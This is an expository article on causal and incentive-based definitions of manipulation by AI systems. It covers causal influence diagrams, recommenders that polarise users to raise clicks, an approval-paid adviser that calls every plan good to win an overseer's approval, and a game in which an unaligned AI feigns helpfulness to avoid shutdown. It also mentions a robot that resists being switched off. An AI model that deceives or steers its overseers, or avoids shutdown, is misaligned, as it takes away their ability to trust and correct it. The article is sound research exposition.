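# Incentive-based and causal definitions of manipulation by AI systems

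## The question and the causal models used to answer it

AI safety researchers who study manipulation ask when it is objectionable for an AI system to change what people believe, want or do. Chatbots, recommender systems and AI advisers all influence their users, and much of that influence is harmless or welcome, so a definition of manipulation has to pick out the influence that is not. Since the early 2020s, several researchers have tried to write a mathematical definition. They build causal models of a system and the people around it, and ask what the system gains from changing a person's beliefs, which effects it acts to produce, and what its influence actually causes.

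The problem is most serious for an *overseer*, the person or body whose approval an AI system needs and whom it may persuade. Suppose an overseer doubts a proposal, then changes her mind and approves it after hearing an argument from a system that reasons better than she does. The change is *conviction* if it happened because of good reasons the system gave her. It is *steering* if the system produced it to get a result, whether or not good reasons support the change. She cannot easily tell which happened, because the obvious test is to check the argument, and the system is better at arguments than she is. The change can also be both, since a system whose goal is her approval may get it by giving her excellent reasons. A useful definition would have to handle that overlap as well as outright lies.

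In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment with 1,242 participants in which conversation with AI systems moved people's beliefs about the answers to trivia questions by 17 percentage points, compared with 9 for conversation with other humans. Some training methods, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, directly reward a language model for producing answers that human raters approve. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) argue that without constraints, such training likely gives the system an incentive to obtain approval by whatever means work, including manipulation.

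Experts disagree about where manipulation begins. Bengio and colleagues describe it as influencing someone to achieve a goal without that person's full awareness or understanding. They contrast it with "rational persuasion", which uses honest and rational arguments so that the person authentically endorses the new belief, but they add that researchers dispute how to separate the two. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) treats manipulation as persuasion that deliberately subverts honesty, transparency and autonomy. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) distinguishes manipulation by its exploitation of vulnerabilities in how people judge, often covertly, whereas persuasion can work through reasons that a person consciously evaluates. It is unclear under these definitions whether an adviser manipulates its overseer if it offers her a sound argument only because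 it is rewarded for her approval, and she does not know about the reward. The argument is honest and rational, but she is not fully aware of the adviser's goal. Carroll and colleagues reviewed the earlier literature and found that notions of manipulation depend on incentives, intent, covertness and harm, but that no consensus definition combines all four.

Researchers can hope to test for incentives, intent and causal effects without first settling whether machines have minds. Definitions of manipulation and deception between humans rely on words such as "believes" and "intends", which are contentious when applied to software. Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022), in *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games*, therefore proposed a functional definition of deception, which refers only to how agents affect each other's behaviour. Their *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games* (2023)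 kept the words "belief" and "intention" but gave both a behavioural meaning, and *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) likewise offers a "behaviourally testable" definition of intention. Carroll and colleagues state that when they refer to a system's intent they make no claim about theory of mind or moral status, and that designers remain responsible for the safety of what they build. Behavioural definitions replace questions about a system's mind with questions about what it would do in different circumstances, and answering those questions takes a causal model.

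### Causal influence diagrams

A *causal influence diagram* is a graph of cause and effect that marks a system's decisions, its utility and everything else it may affect. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gave the form that the later definitions build on. Each node is a variable, an arrow A → B means that A directly affects B, and following the arrows never leads back to the same variable. A decision variable is something the system chooses. A utility variable is a number that the system's training maximises, and no arrows leave it. The other variables are chance variables, which Everitt and colleagues call structure nodes. An arrow into a decision is called an *information link* because it shows what the system can observe when it chooses.

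Ward, MacDermott and colleagues illustrate this with a recommender system. A user prefers either comedy or drama (chance variable X). The system shows comedy, drama or something addictive (decision D). The user watches or does not (chance variable H), and the system gets utility U = 1 if the user watches and 0 otherwise. The arrows are X → D, X → H, D → H and H → U. The arrow X → D is an information link, because the system has inferred the user's taste from past behaviour before it chooses.

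The diagram shows which variables affect which, but not how much. A *structural causal influence model* adds this information. It is a tuple ⟨G, E, F, P⟩, where G is the diagram and E is a set of random background variables, one for each variable in the diagram. F is a set of functions, one for each variable except the decisions, and each function computes its variable's value from the values of the variable's parents in the diagram and its background variable. P is a probability distribution over the background variables, which are independent of one another. All the randomness is in E, so a full assignment of values to E, called a *setting*, determines every other value once the system's behaviour is given. In the recommender model, the background variable for X is comedy or drama with probability 0.5 each, X copies it, and the function for H returns "watch" whenever D = X or D is addictive.

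A decision has no function until the system supplies one, called its *policy*, which maps whatever the information links let the system observe to a choice. An optimal policy is one that maximises expected utility. One optimal policy for the recommender, the helpful policy, shows each user what that user prefers. Another, which Ward and colleagues call the manipulative policy, shows everyone addictive content. Every user watches under either policy, so each policy has a utility of exactly 1. A developer who looks only at the utility cannot tell them apart, and training on that utility alone does not favour the helpful one.

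The arrows must represent causal relationships. According to *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams*, a 2021 forum post, nobody can infer a system's incentives without knowing the causal relationships in its environment, and correlations between the variables are not enough to establish them. The method is most vulnerable here because, as Carroll and colleagues warn, the right nodes and arrows for a real training setup are often ambiguous. For instance, a person's preferences and beliefs may not be distinct enough to represent as separate nodes.

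### Interventions and counterfactuals

An *intervention* sets a variable from outside and follows the consequences through the model. To compute do(D = comedy), one replaces the rule that determined D with the constant "comedy" and leaves every other function alone. D then no longer depends on the variables with arrows into it, which is how intervening differs from observing. Under the recommender's helpful policy, someone who observes that it showed comedy can conclude that the user likes comedy and will watch. If the recommender is forced to show comedy, the choice carries no information about the user's taste, and the chance that the user watches is 0.5.

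An intervention may also replace the old function with a new one. Ward and colleagues model a person whom addictive content does not tempt by changing H to "watch" if and only if D = X. With such a user, the helpful policy still earns 1, but the manipulative policy earns 0. Intervening on the person therefore distinguishes two policies that earn the same in the original model.

A counterfactual question is about what would have happened if something had been different, given what did happen. Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, describe the standard procedure for answering one, which is due to the computer scientist Judea Pearl: use the evidence to update the probabilities of the background variables, then intervene, then compute the outcome. For example, if a recommender shows drama to everybody and a user did not watch, the evidence implies that this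 user prefers comedy. With that preference held fixed, setting D to comedy gives a probability of 1 that the user watches. Without the evidence, the same intervention gives 0.5.

A *nested counterfactual* traces the effect of an intervention along a single causal path. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, a system chooses posts D, which affect both a user's opinion O and the clicks U, and the opinion also affects the clicks. The expression U_{O_d} stands for the clicks that the posts actually shown would get if the user held the opinion that some other posts d would have produced. Suppose the system shows political posts, which harden the user's opinion and get 8 clicks. Apolitical posts would have left the opinion moderate and got 5 clicks, and the same political posts would have got 6 if the opinion had stayed moderate. With d = apolitical, U_{O_d} is 6, so 8 − 6 = 2 clicks result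 from the change in opinion. The total difference between political and apolitical posts, 8 − 5 = 3, also includes the effect of the posts' direct appeal. Everitt and colleagues use nested counterfactuals to define the instrumental control incentive, which exists when a system's decision can change its utility through a given variable.

### Games with several agents

The recommender model represents the person as a function that maps content to viewing behavior. An overseer, however, has her own decisions and stakes, and she may respond differently once she learns what kind of system she faces. For such situations, Hammond and colleagues introduced the *structural causal game*, the same kind of model with several agents, each with its own decisions and utility. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) lists honesty, deception and manipulation among the problems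 to which researchers have applied these games and the single-agent models.

Each agent's best policy now depends on the policies of the others. A policy is a *best response* if no alternative would give its agent higher expected utility while everyone else's policy stays the same. A *Nash equilibrium* is a list of policies, one per agent, in which every policy is a best response to the rest. In symbols, Uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) ≥ Uᵢ(π′ᵢ, π₋ᵢ) for every agent i and every alternative policy π′ᵢ, where Uᵢ is agent i's expected utility and π₋ᵢ denotes the other agents' policies.

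Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022) illustrate this with a game between an AI system and a human. The system is equally likely to be aligned or unaligned with the human's preferences, and only the system observes which it is. The system then either helps humans or does not. The human sees that choice and either leaves the system running or shuts it down. The system gains 10 if it is left running and loses 10 if it is shut down. It gains a further 1 if it helps when aligned or does not help when unaligned, and loses 1 otherwise. The human gains 1 for shutting down an unaligned system or leaving an aligned one running, and loses 1 otherwise.

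Suppose the human shuts down any system that does not help. An unaligned system that does not help is shut down and gets 1 − 10 = −9, while one that helps is spared and gets −1 + 10 = 9, so it helps. An aligned system also helps and gets 11. Since every system helps, the human learns nothing about alignment from seeing a system help. The human expects 0 from either sparing a helpful system or shutting it down, and so cannot do better by changing the rule. These policies therefore form a Nash equilibrium in which the human never shuts down a system.

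The effect of an intervention in a game can depend on whether the other agents know about it. Hammond and colleagues distinguish interventions made before the agents choose their policies, which the agents can react to, from interventions made afterward. In their job-market example, a worker is hard-working or lazy with equal probability and may go to university, which costs 1 if the worker is hard-working and 2 if lazy. A job is worth 5. The firm sees the worker's education but not the worker's temperament. If a lottery decides who goes to university and the firm knows this, a degree carries no information about temperament, so the firm's best response is to hire everyone, and the worker's expected payoff is 4.25. If someone forces the worker to attend without the firm's knowledge, the firm keeps its old rule. The worker's expected payoff is then 3.5 if that rule was to hire graduates and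 −1.5 if it was to turn them away.

### The plan-approval case

The plan-approval case is an invented example, simple enough that each definition can be applied to the same facts. An AI adviser helps an overseer decide whether to approve a plan, which is good with probability 0.3 and bad with probability 0.7. The adviser sees whether the plan is good or bad and reports "good" or "bad". The overseer sees only the report. She gains 1 from approving a good plan, loses 1 from approving a bad one, and gets 0 from rejecting. If she assigns probability p to the plan being good, the expected value of approving is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, so she approves when p is at least 0.5. Without an adviser, her p is 0.3 and the expected value of approving is −0.4, so she rejects.

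The adviser has two versions. The *shared-payoff adviser* earns whatever the overseer earns, and it reports truthfully. The *approval-paid adviser* earns 1 for any approval and 0 for a rejection. When the overseer trusts it, this adviser always reports "good" and earns 1 every time, whereas truthful reports would earn it 0.3 on average.

In a causal influence diagram of this case, the plan's quality Q has an information link to the report R, the report affects the overseer's belief B (her p after hearing it), the belief affects her approval A, and the approval affects the adviser's utility. For the shared-payoff adviser, Q also affects utility directly, because its earnings depend on whether the plan she approved was good. A trusting overseer has B = 1 after "good" and B = 0 after "bad". If the case is drawn as a game instead, A is the overseer's own decision, with an information link from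 R. The diagram then has no node B, and her belief appears only in how she acts.

| Plan | Probability | Shared-payoff adviser reports | Overseer gets | Approval-paid adviser reports | Overseer gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.3 | "good" | 1 | "good" | 1 |
| Bad | 0.7 | "bad" | 0 | "good" | −1 |
| Expected payoff | | | 0.3 | | −0.4 |

Her expected payoff is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3 with the shared-payoff adviser and 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × (−1) = −0.4 with the approval-paid adviser, so the approval-paid adviser leaves her worse off than having no adviser. When the plan is good, both advisers make the same true report, she approves, and she gains 1. They differ in what they would have reported about a bad plan, which she cannot learn from the one conversation she had.

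The figure of −0.4 depends on her trust. Truthful reports from the shared-payoff adviser and trust from the overseer form a Nash equilibrium, since neither could gain by changing policy. If the approval-paid adviser is then substituted without her knowledge, she keeps approving every plan it calls good. If she is told before she chooses her policy, she can respond. A report of "good" sent regardless of quality leaves p at 0.3, so she rejects. She never approves a plan in any equilibrium of this second game. If one report made approval more likely than the other, the adviser would always send it, and it would carry no information. If both reports made approval equally likely, only 30% of the plans she approved would be good. She therefore gets 0, because she rejects the good plans along with the bad ones. The basic case holds her trust fixed, so she approves after "good" and rejects after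 "bad", whichever adviser she has.

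## Manipulation as an incentive to influence what a person believes

Manipulators usually benefit from the change they cause in another person, and some definitions of manipulation between humans require such a benefit. Carroll and colleagues apply this idea to AI by defining a system as having an incentive for a behaviour if that behaviour increases its reward during training. For an incentive to influence a person's beliefs, the relevant reward is the part that comes from changing those beliefs. The definition of an *instrumental control incentive* isolates that part with a nested counterfactual.

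### The definition and its graphical test

Everitt and colleagues state the definition for a model with a single decision D. Let X be the variable of interest, let U be the system's total utility, and let pa stand for whatever the system observes when it decides. There is an instrumental control incentive on X, given pa, if for every optimal policy π* some alternative decision d gives

E_π*[U_{X_d} | pa] ≠ E_π*[U | pa].

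The right-hand side is an optimal system's expected utility, given what it has observed. The left-hand side is its expected utility if X took the value that d would have produced, while everything else responded to the decision the system actually made. The condition means that the system's influence on X affects its expected utility. Everitt, Fox and colleagues describe the same idea with two copies of the decision. One copy affects the world only through X, and the other affects it in every other way. The incentive exists if changing only the first copy would change the utility.

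In the earlier example, where political posts were the optimal choice, the left-hand side is 6 clicks and the right-hand side is 8, so the system has an instrumental control incentive on the reader's opinion.

An older concept, *value of control*, measures what a system would gain from a power it may not have. X has positive value of control if

max_π E_π[U] < max_{π,g} E_π[U_g],

where g is a new function for X that the system may choose freely. A chess program, in an example from Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, would always benefit from control over its opponent's immediate resignation, even if it has no way to bring that about. Resignation then has value of control but no instrumental control incentive.

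The reverse can also happen. In the plan-approval case, the adviser rewarded for approval already gets the maximum reward of 1 every time from a trusting overseer. Direct control of her belief would add nothing, so her belief has no value of control for this adviser, even though its entire reward depends on what she believes. A developer relying on value of control would therefore miss the adviser they should worry about most.

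Computing either quantity requires a full model with functions and probabilities, which developers rarely have. But Everitt and colleagues proved that the diagram alone is enough to determine whether an instrumental control incentive is possible. It is possible if and only if a directed path runs from the decision D through X to a utility variable. They call this test sound and complete.

The test is sound because, without such a path, no choice of functions and probabilities can produce the incentive. If no path leads from D to X, the system's decision doesn't affect X, and if no path leads from X to the utility, changing X doesn't affect the utility. In both cases, the two sides of the formula are equal.

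The test is complete because, wherever there is a path, at least one choice of functions produces the incentive. In the proof's example, the decision is 0 or 1, each variable along the path copies the one before it, and every other variable is 0. The only optimal decision is 1, which gives a utility of 1. If X had the value that a decision of 0 would give it, the utility would be 0. So no test that uses only the diagram could rule out more cases than this one.

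Even though the criterion is complete, a system can have the path without having the incentive. Suppose the overseer in the plan-approval case ignores reports, so her p stays at 0.3 and she always rejects. The diagram may still contain the path from report to belief to approval to utility, but the adviser rewarded for approval gets a utility of 0 whatever it reports, and both sides of the formula are 0. As Carroll and colleagues point out, a system whose outputs barely affect people is unlikely to have an incentive to change those people.

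### Recommender systems and user tampering

Everitt and colleagues apply the test to a system that chooses posts to maximise clicks. Their diagram contains the user's original opinions, the system's model of those opinions, the posts, the opinions the user holds after seeing the posts, and the clicks. All of these except the decision itself can have value of control. Only the influenced opinions and the clicks lie on a path from the posts to the utility, so only these two can have an instrumental control incentive. The designers want the incentive on clicks, since it is what makes the system show interesting posts. They do not want the one on opinions, which could lead the system to make users more emotional because emotional users are easier to predict. The diagram marks both in the same way, and someone has to decide which of them is objectionable. (A changed objective, which rewards the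 clicks that users would give if their opinions had stayed the same, removes the path through opinions.)

The incentive covers only influence that helps the system meet its objective. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) describes a recommender whose persuasive videos are also the ones users would click on with their original preferences. Such a system can change users' preferences without gaining from the change. Carey defines a separate "impact incentive" for such side effects, which exists when every optimal policy moves a variable more than a chosen distance from where a baseline policy would leave it.

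In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) extended the analysis to systems that make many recommendations in a row. Such a system can give up clicks now to get more later. It observes only the user's clicks, and users with different preferences can have identical click records. In their example, Alice and Bob have clicked on the same three articles about student politics, Alice because politics interests her and Bob because his friends are in the cover photos. Alice is more likely than Bob to click on an article about federal politics. The diagram therefore needs a node for hidden preferences, with arrows into it from earlier recommendations and out of it to later clicks. A path then runs from each recommendation through the user's later preferences to later reward.

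Kasirzadeh and Evans call the strategic use of that path *user tampering* and define it at two levels. Tampering is *learnable* if the system can raise its expected reward by affecting the user's preferences. A system *exploits* tampering if, in some situation, it recommends something different from what it would have learned to recommend through the same training in a world where recommendations did not affect preferences.

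Their simulation had left-wing, centrist and right-wing sources of articles. Each simulated user had a probability of clicking on articles from each source, capped at 0.75. A "strong left" user, for example, started at 0.4 for left-wing articles and 0.1 for each of the others. Whenever a partisan user received an article from the opposing side, the simulation multiplied the user's probability of clicking on articles from their own side by a random factor that averaged more than 1. Centrists did not react this way. Kasirzadeh and Evans trained the recommender on five users, with 30 recommendations per session. They used a simple form of Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run reward of each action, because it provably converges to the best policy.

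A rough calculation shows why tampering could increase clicks. If nothing else changed, showing the strong-left user 30 left-wing articles would get 30 × 0.4 = 12 expected clicks. If eight right-wing articles were enough to push the user to the cap, showing those eight and then 22 left-wing articles would get 8 × 0.1 + 22 × 0.75 = 17.3 expected clicks.

The trained system learned such a strategy. In 10,000 test sessions per user, it spent roughly the first quarter of a session identifying which side a partisan user was on. In the second quarter it mostly recommended articles from the opposing side, despite their low click rate, and in the second half it mostly recommended articles from the user's own side. It did not use this strategy on the centrist user, whom it could not polarise. The same three phases appeared with users who were not included in training.

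The simulation shows that an ordinary learning method will find and use such a path when there is one, but it cannot show that real users polarise like this, because Kasirzadeh and Evans built the effect into it, in a form they call greatly simplified. It is also unclear how much the tampering increased the system's reward. They compared the system with a cruder policy, which earned similar rewards by recommending at random for the first third of a session and then sticking with whichever source had done best. They take this as evidence that safer policies with similar rewards exist. But about a third of the crude policy's first ten recommendations to a partisan user come from the opposing side, so it polarises people too, by accident. A policy that never polarised anyone would have been a better comparison.

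The strength of an incentive can also depend on how long the interaction lasts. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) models an adviser that earns reward for approval in each round and can put effort into making a person more reliant on it. The person follows the advice with probability ε and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. Messages that build reliance take effort now but raise ε in later rounds. In Oberman's worked example, the best policy cultivates reliance in sessions of sixteen rounds but never in sessions of fifteen. The same kind of path is present at both lengths, and the graphical test gives the same result for both. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not help to compare the strengths of different incentives.

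### Overseers and the two advisers

The same reasoning applies to a person who supervises an AI system. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has suggested that an advanced system would seek to manipulate its human overseer to obtain reward, and Everitt and colleagues interpret this as an instrumental control incentive on the overseer's behaviour. When people's ratings of a system's outputs determine its reward, a causal path runs from the output through the rater's judgement to the reward.

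*Scalable oversight* is a family of proposals for helping people supervise systems that they could not evaluate alone, typically by giving them an AI helper that points out errors. Even with a helper, there is still a causal path from the system's output through the overseer's belief to the reward. The helper adds another path from the output to her belief, through the helper's advice, so the system may also have an incentive to mislead the helper.

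A helper can still do a lot of good without changing the result of the graphical test. Suppose that in the plan-approval case a helper exposes 90% of the bad plans that the adviser calls good and never objects to a good plan, and that the overseer rejects every plan the helper exposes. The approval-paid adviser now earns 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37 by always reporting "good", compared with 0.3 for reporting truthfully. Its gain from misreporting falls from 0.7 to 0.07, and the overseer's expected payoff rises from −0.4 to 0.3 − 0.07 = 0.23.

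Without a helper, the formula applies directly to the two advisers in the plan-approval case. The decision is the report R, and the variable of interest is the overseer's belief B. For each adviser and each kind of plan, the formula compares the adviser's reward with the reward it would get if the overseer held the belief that the other report would have produced.

| Adviser | Plan | Optimal report | Adviser earns | Adviser would earn with the other belief | Difference |
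|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared-payoff | Good | "good" | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Shared-payoff | Bad | "bad" | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Approval-paid | Good | "good" | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Approval-paid | Bad | "good" | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Both advisers have an instrumental control incentive on the overseer's belief, whatever the plan. The honest one has it because it earns nothing from a good plan unless she believes the plan is good and approves it. The effect is also the same size for both advisers, with a difference of 1 in every row. Conviction and steering both work by changing her belief, and the formula shows only that the change matters to the adviser.

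Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, reaches the same conclusion about an overseer who can veto an AI system's actions. Honest and manipulative systems both affect her decision through what she observes, so both pass the path test. Clark proposes also holding her observations truthful and checking whether the system's best policy loses anything. If it loses nothing, the system depends only on her having an accurate view of what it does.

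The step also works in the plan-approval case if we fix the overseer's belief at the truth, so that B = 1 for a good plan and 0 for a bad one. The shared-payoff adviser still earns 0.3 on average, while the approval-paid adviser drops from 1 to 0.3. Fixing the belief this way separates the two advisers, but it requires knowing which plans are good, and the overseer needs an adviser because she doesn't know that. Clark concedes a similar problem with the criterion, which classifies every reduction in an overseer's willingness to intervene as manipulation once she can no longer evaluate what a system does.

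### Objections and replies

Carroll and colleagues argue that an incentive is neither sufficient nor necessary for manipulation. It is not sufficient because a system may never learn to act on it, for example because it has too little data or capacity, or because training leads it to another strategy. It is not necessary because a system with random initial settings could, with extremely low probability, behave as manipulatively as possible before any training. A more realistic case is a language model that learns manipulative phrases by imitating text from the internet. Its training rewards it for matching the text, whether or not the phrases would influence what a reader believes.

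These points rule out the incentive as a definition of manipulation, but Carroll and colleagues still consider it useful. They expect training incentives to cause a significant share of the manipulative behaviour that systems learn in practice, and they note that changing the incentives could stop a system from learning it. The distinction between learnable and exploited tampering answers the first half of the objection similarly, because it treats the incentive as a precondition and the system's actual policy as a separate question. Carey and colleagues add that incentive analysis evaluates a whole way of training systems, so developers can use it before they have a trained model to test.

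The objection about tutors concerns influence that nobody minds. Carroll and colleagues describe a system that chooses the order of mathematics exercises to improve what students learn. Its reward depends on changing the students' beliefs, and it would be useless if it did not pursue that incentive. Some researchers have proposed treating all intentional influence as manipulative, whether or not it does harm, which would make the tutor manipulative. The formula includes neither consent nor the truth of what the students come to believe, so exempting the tutor or the shared-payoff adviser requires a further condition. For the tutor, that condition could be consent, since the students have agreed to be taught and Carroll and colleagues suggest that people can meaningfully consent to influence.

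The hardest objection to answer is that the same system can have or lack the incentive depending on which variables the diagram includes. In Carey's example, a Q-learning system observes a state, acts, and receives a reward that depends on the next state. If the diagram shows the system maximising the reward, a path runs from the action through the next state to the utility. But the diagram can equally show the system maximising its own estimate of the reward, computed from the current state and the action. No path then runs through the next state, so the incentive disappears. Both diagrams describe the same physical system, which may shape the next state just as effectively in either case.

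This matters for overseers because developers often train a language model against a second model that predicts human approval. Suppose the adviser rewarded for approval is trained this way, and the predictor has learned from past conversations that the overseer approves whatever the adviser calls good. A diagram with predicted approval as the utility has no path through the overseer's belief, yet the adviser will report "good" every time. The diagram has to include the process that produced the predictor to show where this behaviour comes from. Carey and colleagues similarly warn that the absence of an incentive on one variable means little if another variable can act as a proxy for it.

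Everitt and colleagues reply that the causal relationships often follow directly from the designers' choices about a system and its objective. This helps with the parts that engineers build, but much less with the human overseer, because nobody designed the boundary between her beliefs and her preferences. Researchers have also worked on deriving which variables count as decisions from more basic causal assumptions, but Carey notes that the answer still depends on how the modeller classifies the variables.

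Carroll and colleagues also worry that an AI system may not divide the world into the categories that humans use. Its planning might not look like planning to influence anyone's mental state, even if that is the result. This is a serious problem for methods that look for manipulation inside the system, but less so for the incentive test, which depends on how outputs affect people and how people affect reward. If reports change the overseer's belief and her belief changes the adviser's earnings, the causal path exists whether or not the adviser has any concept of belief.

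Most of these objections fault the test for a judgment it was not meant to make. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) describes the analysis as descriptive, meaning that it identifies what a system has an incentive to do, given a causal graph. Clark likewise treats the path as marking a channel, and holds that one must establish separately whether the system can use that channel and would gain by doing so. A path through a person's beliefs warns that the system could gain by influencing those beliefs, so the payoffs should be checked. In the plan-approval case, calling a bad plan good raises the approval-paid adviser's payoff by 1 and lowers the shared-payoff adviser's by 1.

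## Intent: which effects a system acts in order to produce

An adviser with an incentive on the overseer's belief could gain by changing what she thinks, but this doesn't establish that it reports as it does in order to change her mind. Carroll and colleagues therefore treat intent as a separate component of manipulation, which could help identify systems that reliably act on their incentives to influence people. On their account, a system has intent if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. They acknowledge that researchers have not agreed on what it means to understand a system this way. Philosophers also disagree about how much intent manipulation requires. Some definitions require the manipulator to exploit a person's weaknesses on purpose, while the philosopher Marcia Baron argues that it is enough to pursue an aim and be reckless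 about the means.

Causal definitions use a counterfactual test of intent instead of referring to planning. A system acts in order to produce an outcome if it would no longer prefer that action were the outcome going to happen anyway. In an example from Ward and colleagues, Alice waters her plants in order to make them grow, because she would not want to water them if they were certain to grow without it. Watering may also wet the path, but she would still water the plants if the path were going to get wet anyway, so she does not water them in order to wet the path.

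### Legal intent and a first causal definition

*Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) draws on English and American criminal law to list twelve requirements for a definition of intent that could apply to software. The law distinguishes *direct intent*, where the agent aims at a result, from *oblique intent*, which covers side-effects that the agent knows are virtually certain. The standard example is an owner who bombs his own plane to collect the insurance. The passengers' deaths are not his purpose, but English law can still treat them as murder.

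Several of Ashton's requirements for intent matter for an adviser that persuades people. An intended result must be foreseeable but need not be likely, since otherwise an assassin who fires from very far away could claim not to have intended a hit. Intent depends on what the agent believes, not on whether the act succeeds, so someone who plants a fake bomb that he thinks is real has the same intent as someone who plants a working one. Whoever intends an end also intends the necessary means. An English court found that a man who bribed a mayor to expose corruption had still intended to corrupt a public official.

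Under Ashton's own definition, an agent directly intends a result if it had alternatives, could observe or infer the result, foresaw that its action could cause it, and either aimed at the result or had another action that it expected to be less likely to cause it. Ashton defends the second option as a description of what courts do, since they cannot observe a defendant's aims. But taken literally, it also covers foreseen side-effects. The plane's owner could have left the bomb at home, which would have been less likely to kill anyone, so he would count as directly intending the deaths.

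Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, used the counterfactual question instead. Their agent has a utility function and assigns probabilities to different causal models and settings. To find out what it intends by an action a, they compare a with a *reference set* of other actions, REF(a). The agent intends to affect the variables O if some set O′ that includes O satisfies

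E_a[U] ≤ max_{a′ ∈ REF(a)} E_{a′}[U_{O′_a}],

and no smaller set within O′ does. The left-hand side is the agent's expected utility from a. The right-hand side is the most it could expect from a reference action if the variables in O′ took the values that a would have given them. Once those values are secure, the agent has no further reason to prefer a.

Ashton applied this definition to the plane example in a companion paper, *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021). The insurance is worth 100 to the owner, going shopping instead is worth 1, and the deaths are worth a negative amount k, so bombing the plane is worth 100 + k. If the payout came anyway, shopping would be worth 101, more than bombing, so the owner intends to affect the payout. If only the deaths happened anyway, shopping would be worth 1 + k, less than bombing, so he does not intend to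 affect the deaths.

This result agrees with the owner's defence, so Ashton adds a definition of oblique intent. An agent obliquely intends a side-effect if its probability exceeds a chosen threshold, either given the action or given that the intended result occurs. The second condition covers a bomb that works only 1.5% of the time, where the deaths are unlikely overall but certain if the owner gets paid.

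An agent can intend to affect a variable without intending a particular outcome. A surgeon who operates on a patient with lung cancer intends to affect whether the patient lives, but does not intend the patient's death, even if the operation causes it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore add that an agent intends to bring about a value of the variable only if that value is possible and no other possible value has higher expected utility. The second of these conditions later needed repair.

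### The three steps of the 2024 definition

Ward and colleagues kept the comparison with reference choices but applied it directly to outcomes. Their first version generalises the example of the plants. Under this version, an agent intended an outcome if it would have done just as well by choosing some alternative action, had that alternative been certain to produce the same outcome.

In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. Suppose the payout is worth 100 to him and the garage 20, so the fire earns him 80 and leaving the garage alone earns him 0. If the payout came without a fire, leaving the garage alone would earn him 100 and he would no longer prefer the fire, so he intends the payout. If Alice's car were going to be destroyed anyway, leaving the garage alone would still earn him 0 and he would still prefer the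 fire, so the loss of the car is a side-effect.

The same test also identifies the means a system intends. A robot that fetches coffee must get the beans, work the espresso machine and resist anyone who tries to switch it off before it finishes. The robot intends all of these steps, because it could skip any step that was sure to happen anyway. The overseer's belief is likewise an intended means for any adviser whose reward depends on her approval.

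An agent may also have several reasons for acting, none of which is sufficient alone. Ward and colleagues describe a donor, also called Alice, who wants to help people, look good to her friends and get a tax deduction, but would not donate for only one of these benefits. Suppose each benefit is worth 4 and the donation costs 5, so donating gives her 12 − 5 = 7. If she got one benefit without donating, keeping her money would give her only 4. She would still donate, so the first version implies that she intends none of the benefits.

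The second version therefore counts an outcome as intended if it belongs to a larger set of outcomes that passes the test, provided that no smaller set within it passes. Any two of the three benefits are together worth 8, which is more than 7, so each benefit belongs to a pair that passes, and Alice intends all three. Donating also signs her up for the charity's newsletter, but she does not intend to receive it, because adding the newsletter to a pair makes no difference to whether the pair passes.

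The third version allows an agent to intend an outcome in some settings but not others. For example, a spy signals to submarines, hoping to send them into a minefield that may lie to the east or the west. The spy intends them to go east only when the mines are in the east. Sometimes the signal fails to arrive and the submarines choose a direction at random. If they then sail into the mines, the spy did not intentionally cause it, since they would have gone there whatever signal the spy had sent.

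Put formally, let π be the agent's policy, π̂ a reference policy and U the agent's total utility. The agent intentionally causes the outcome of the variables O in setting e if it is possible to choose a set of variables Y, and a set of settings for each of them (together called W), that meet three conditions:

1. Y includes O, and e is among the settings chosen for every variable in O.
2. E_π[U] ≤ E_π̂[U_{Y_π|W}].
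3. Y and the sets of settings are *subset-minimal*: removing any variables or settings would make the inequality false.

The first condition allows the outcome to be one part of a larger reason. The left-hand side of the second is what the agent expects from its own policy, π. The right-hand side is what it would expect from the reference policy if the variables in Y took the values π would have given them, but only in the settings in W. In all other settings, they respond to the reference policy. Ward and colleagues call this partial fixing a *contextual intervention*.

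The third condition, subset-minimality, excludes side-effects. If Bob got the payout anyway and Alice's car were also destroyed anyway, he would again have no reason to start the fire, so the payout and the car together satisfy the inequality. But the payout satisfies it alone, so the condition removes the car. The condition also applies to settings, where it removes the submarines' lucky wrong turns.

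### What the definition implies

Ward and colleagues prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an *actual cause* of that outcome in the agent's own model. Roughly, this means the decision and the outcome both happened, and the outcome would have been different if the agent had decided differently. The proof relies on W being minimal. If the reference policy would have led to the same outcome in some setting, fixing the outcome there would change nothing, so that setting would not be in W.

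The words "in the agent's own model" matter. In a well-known philosophical example, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him, loses control of the car from nerves, and runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he did not cause it intentionally, because he did not know that the pedestrian was his uncle.

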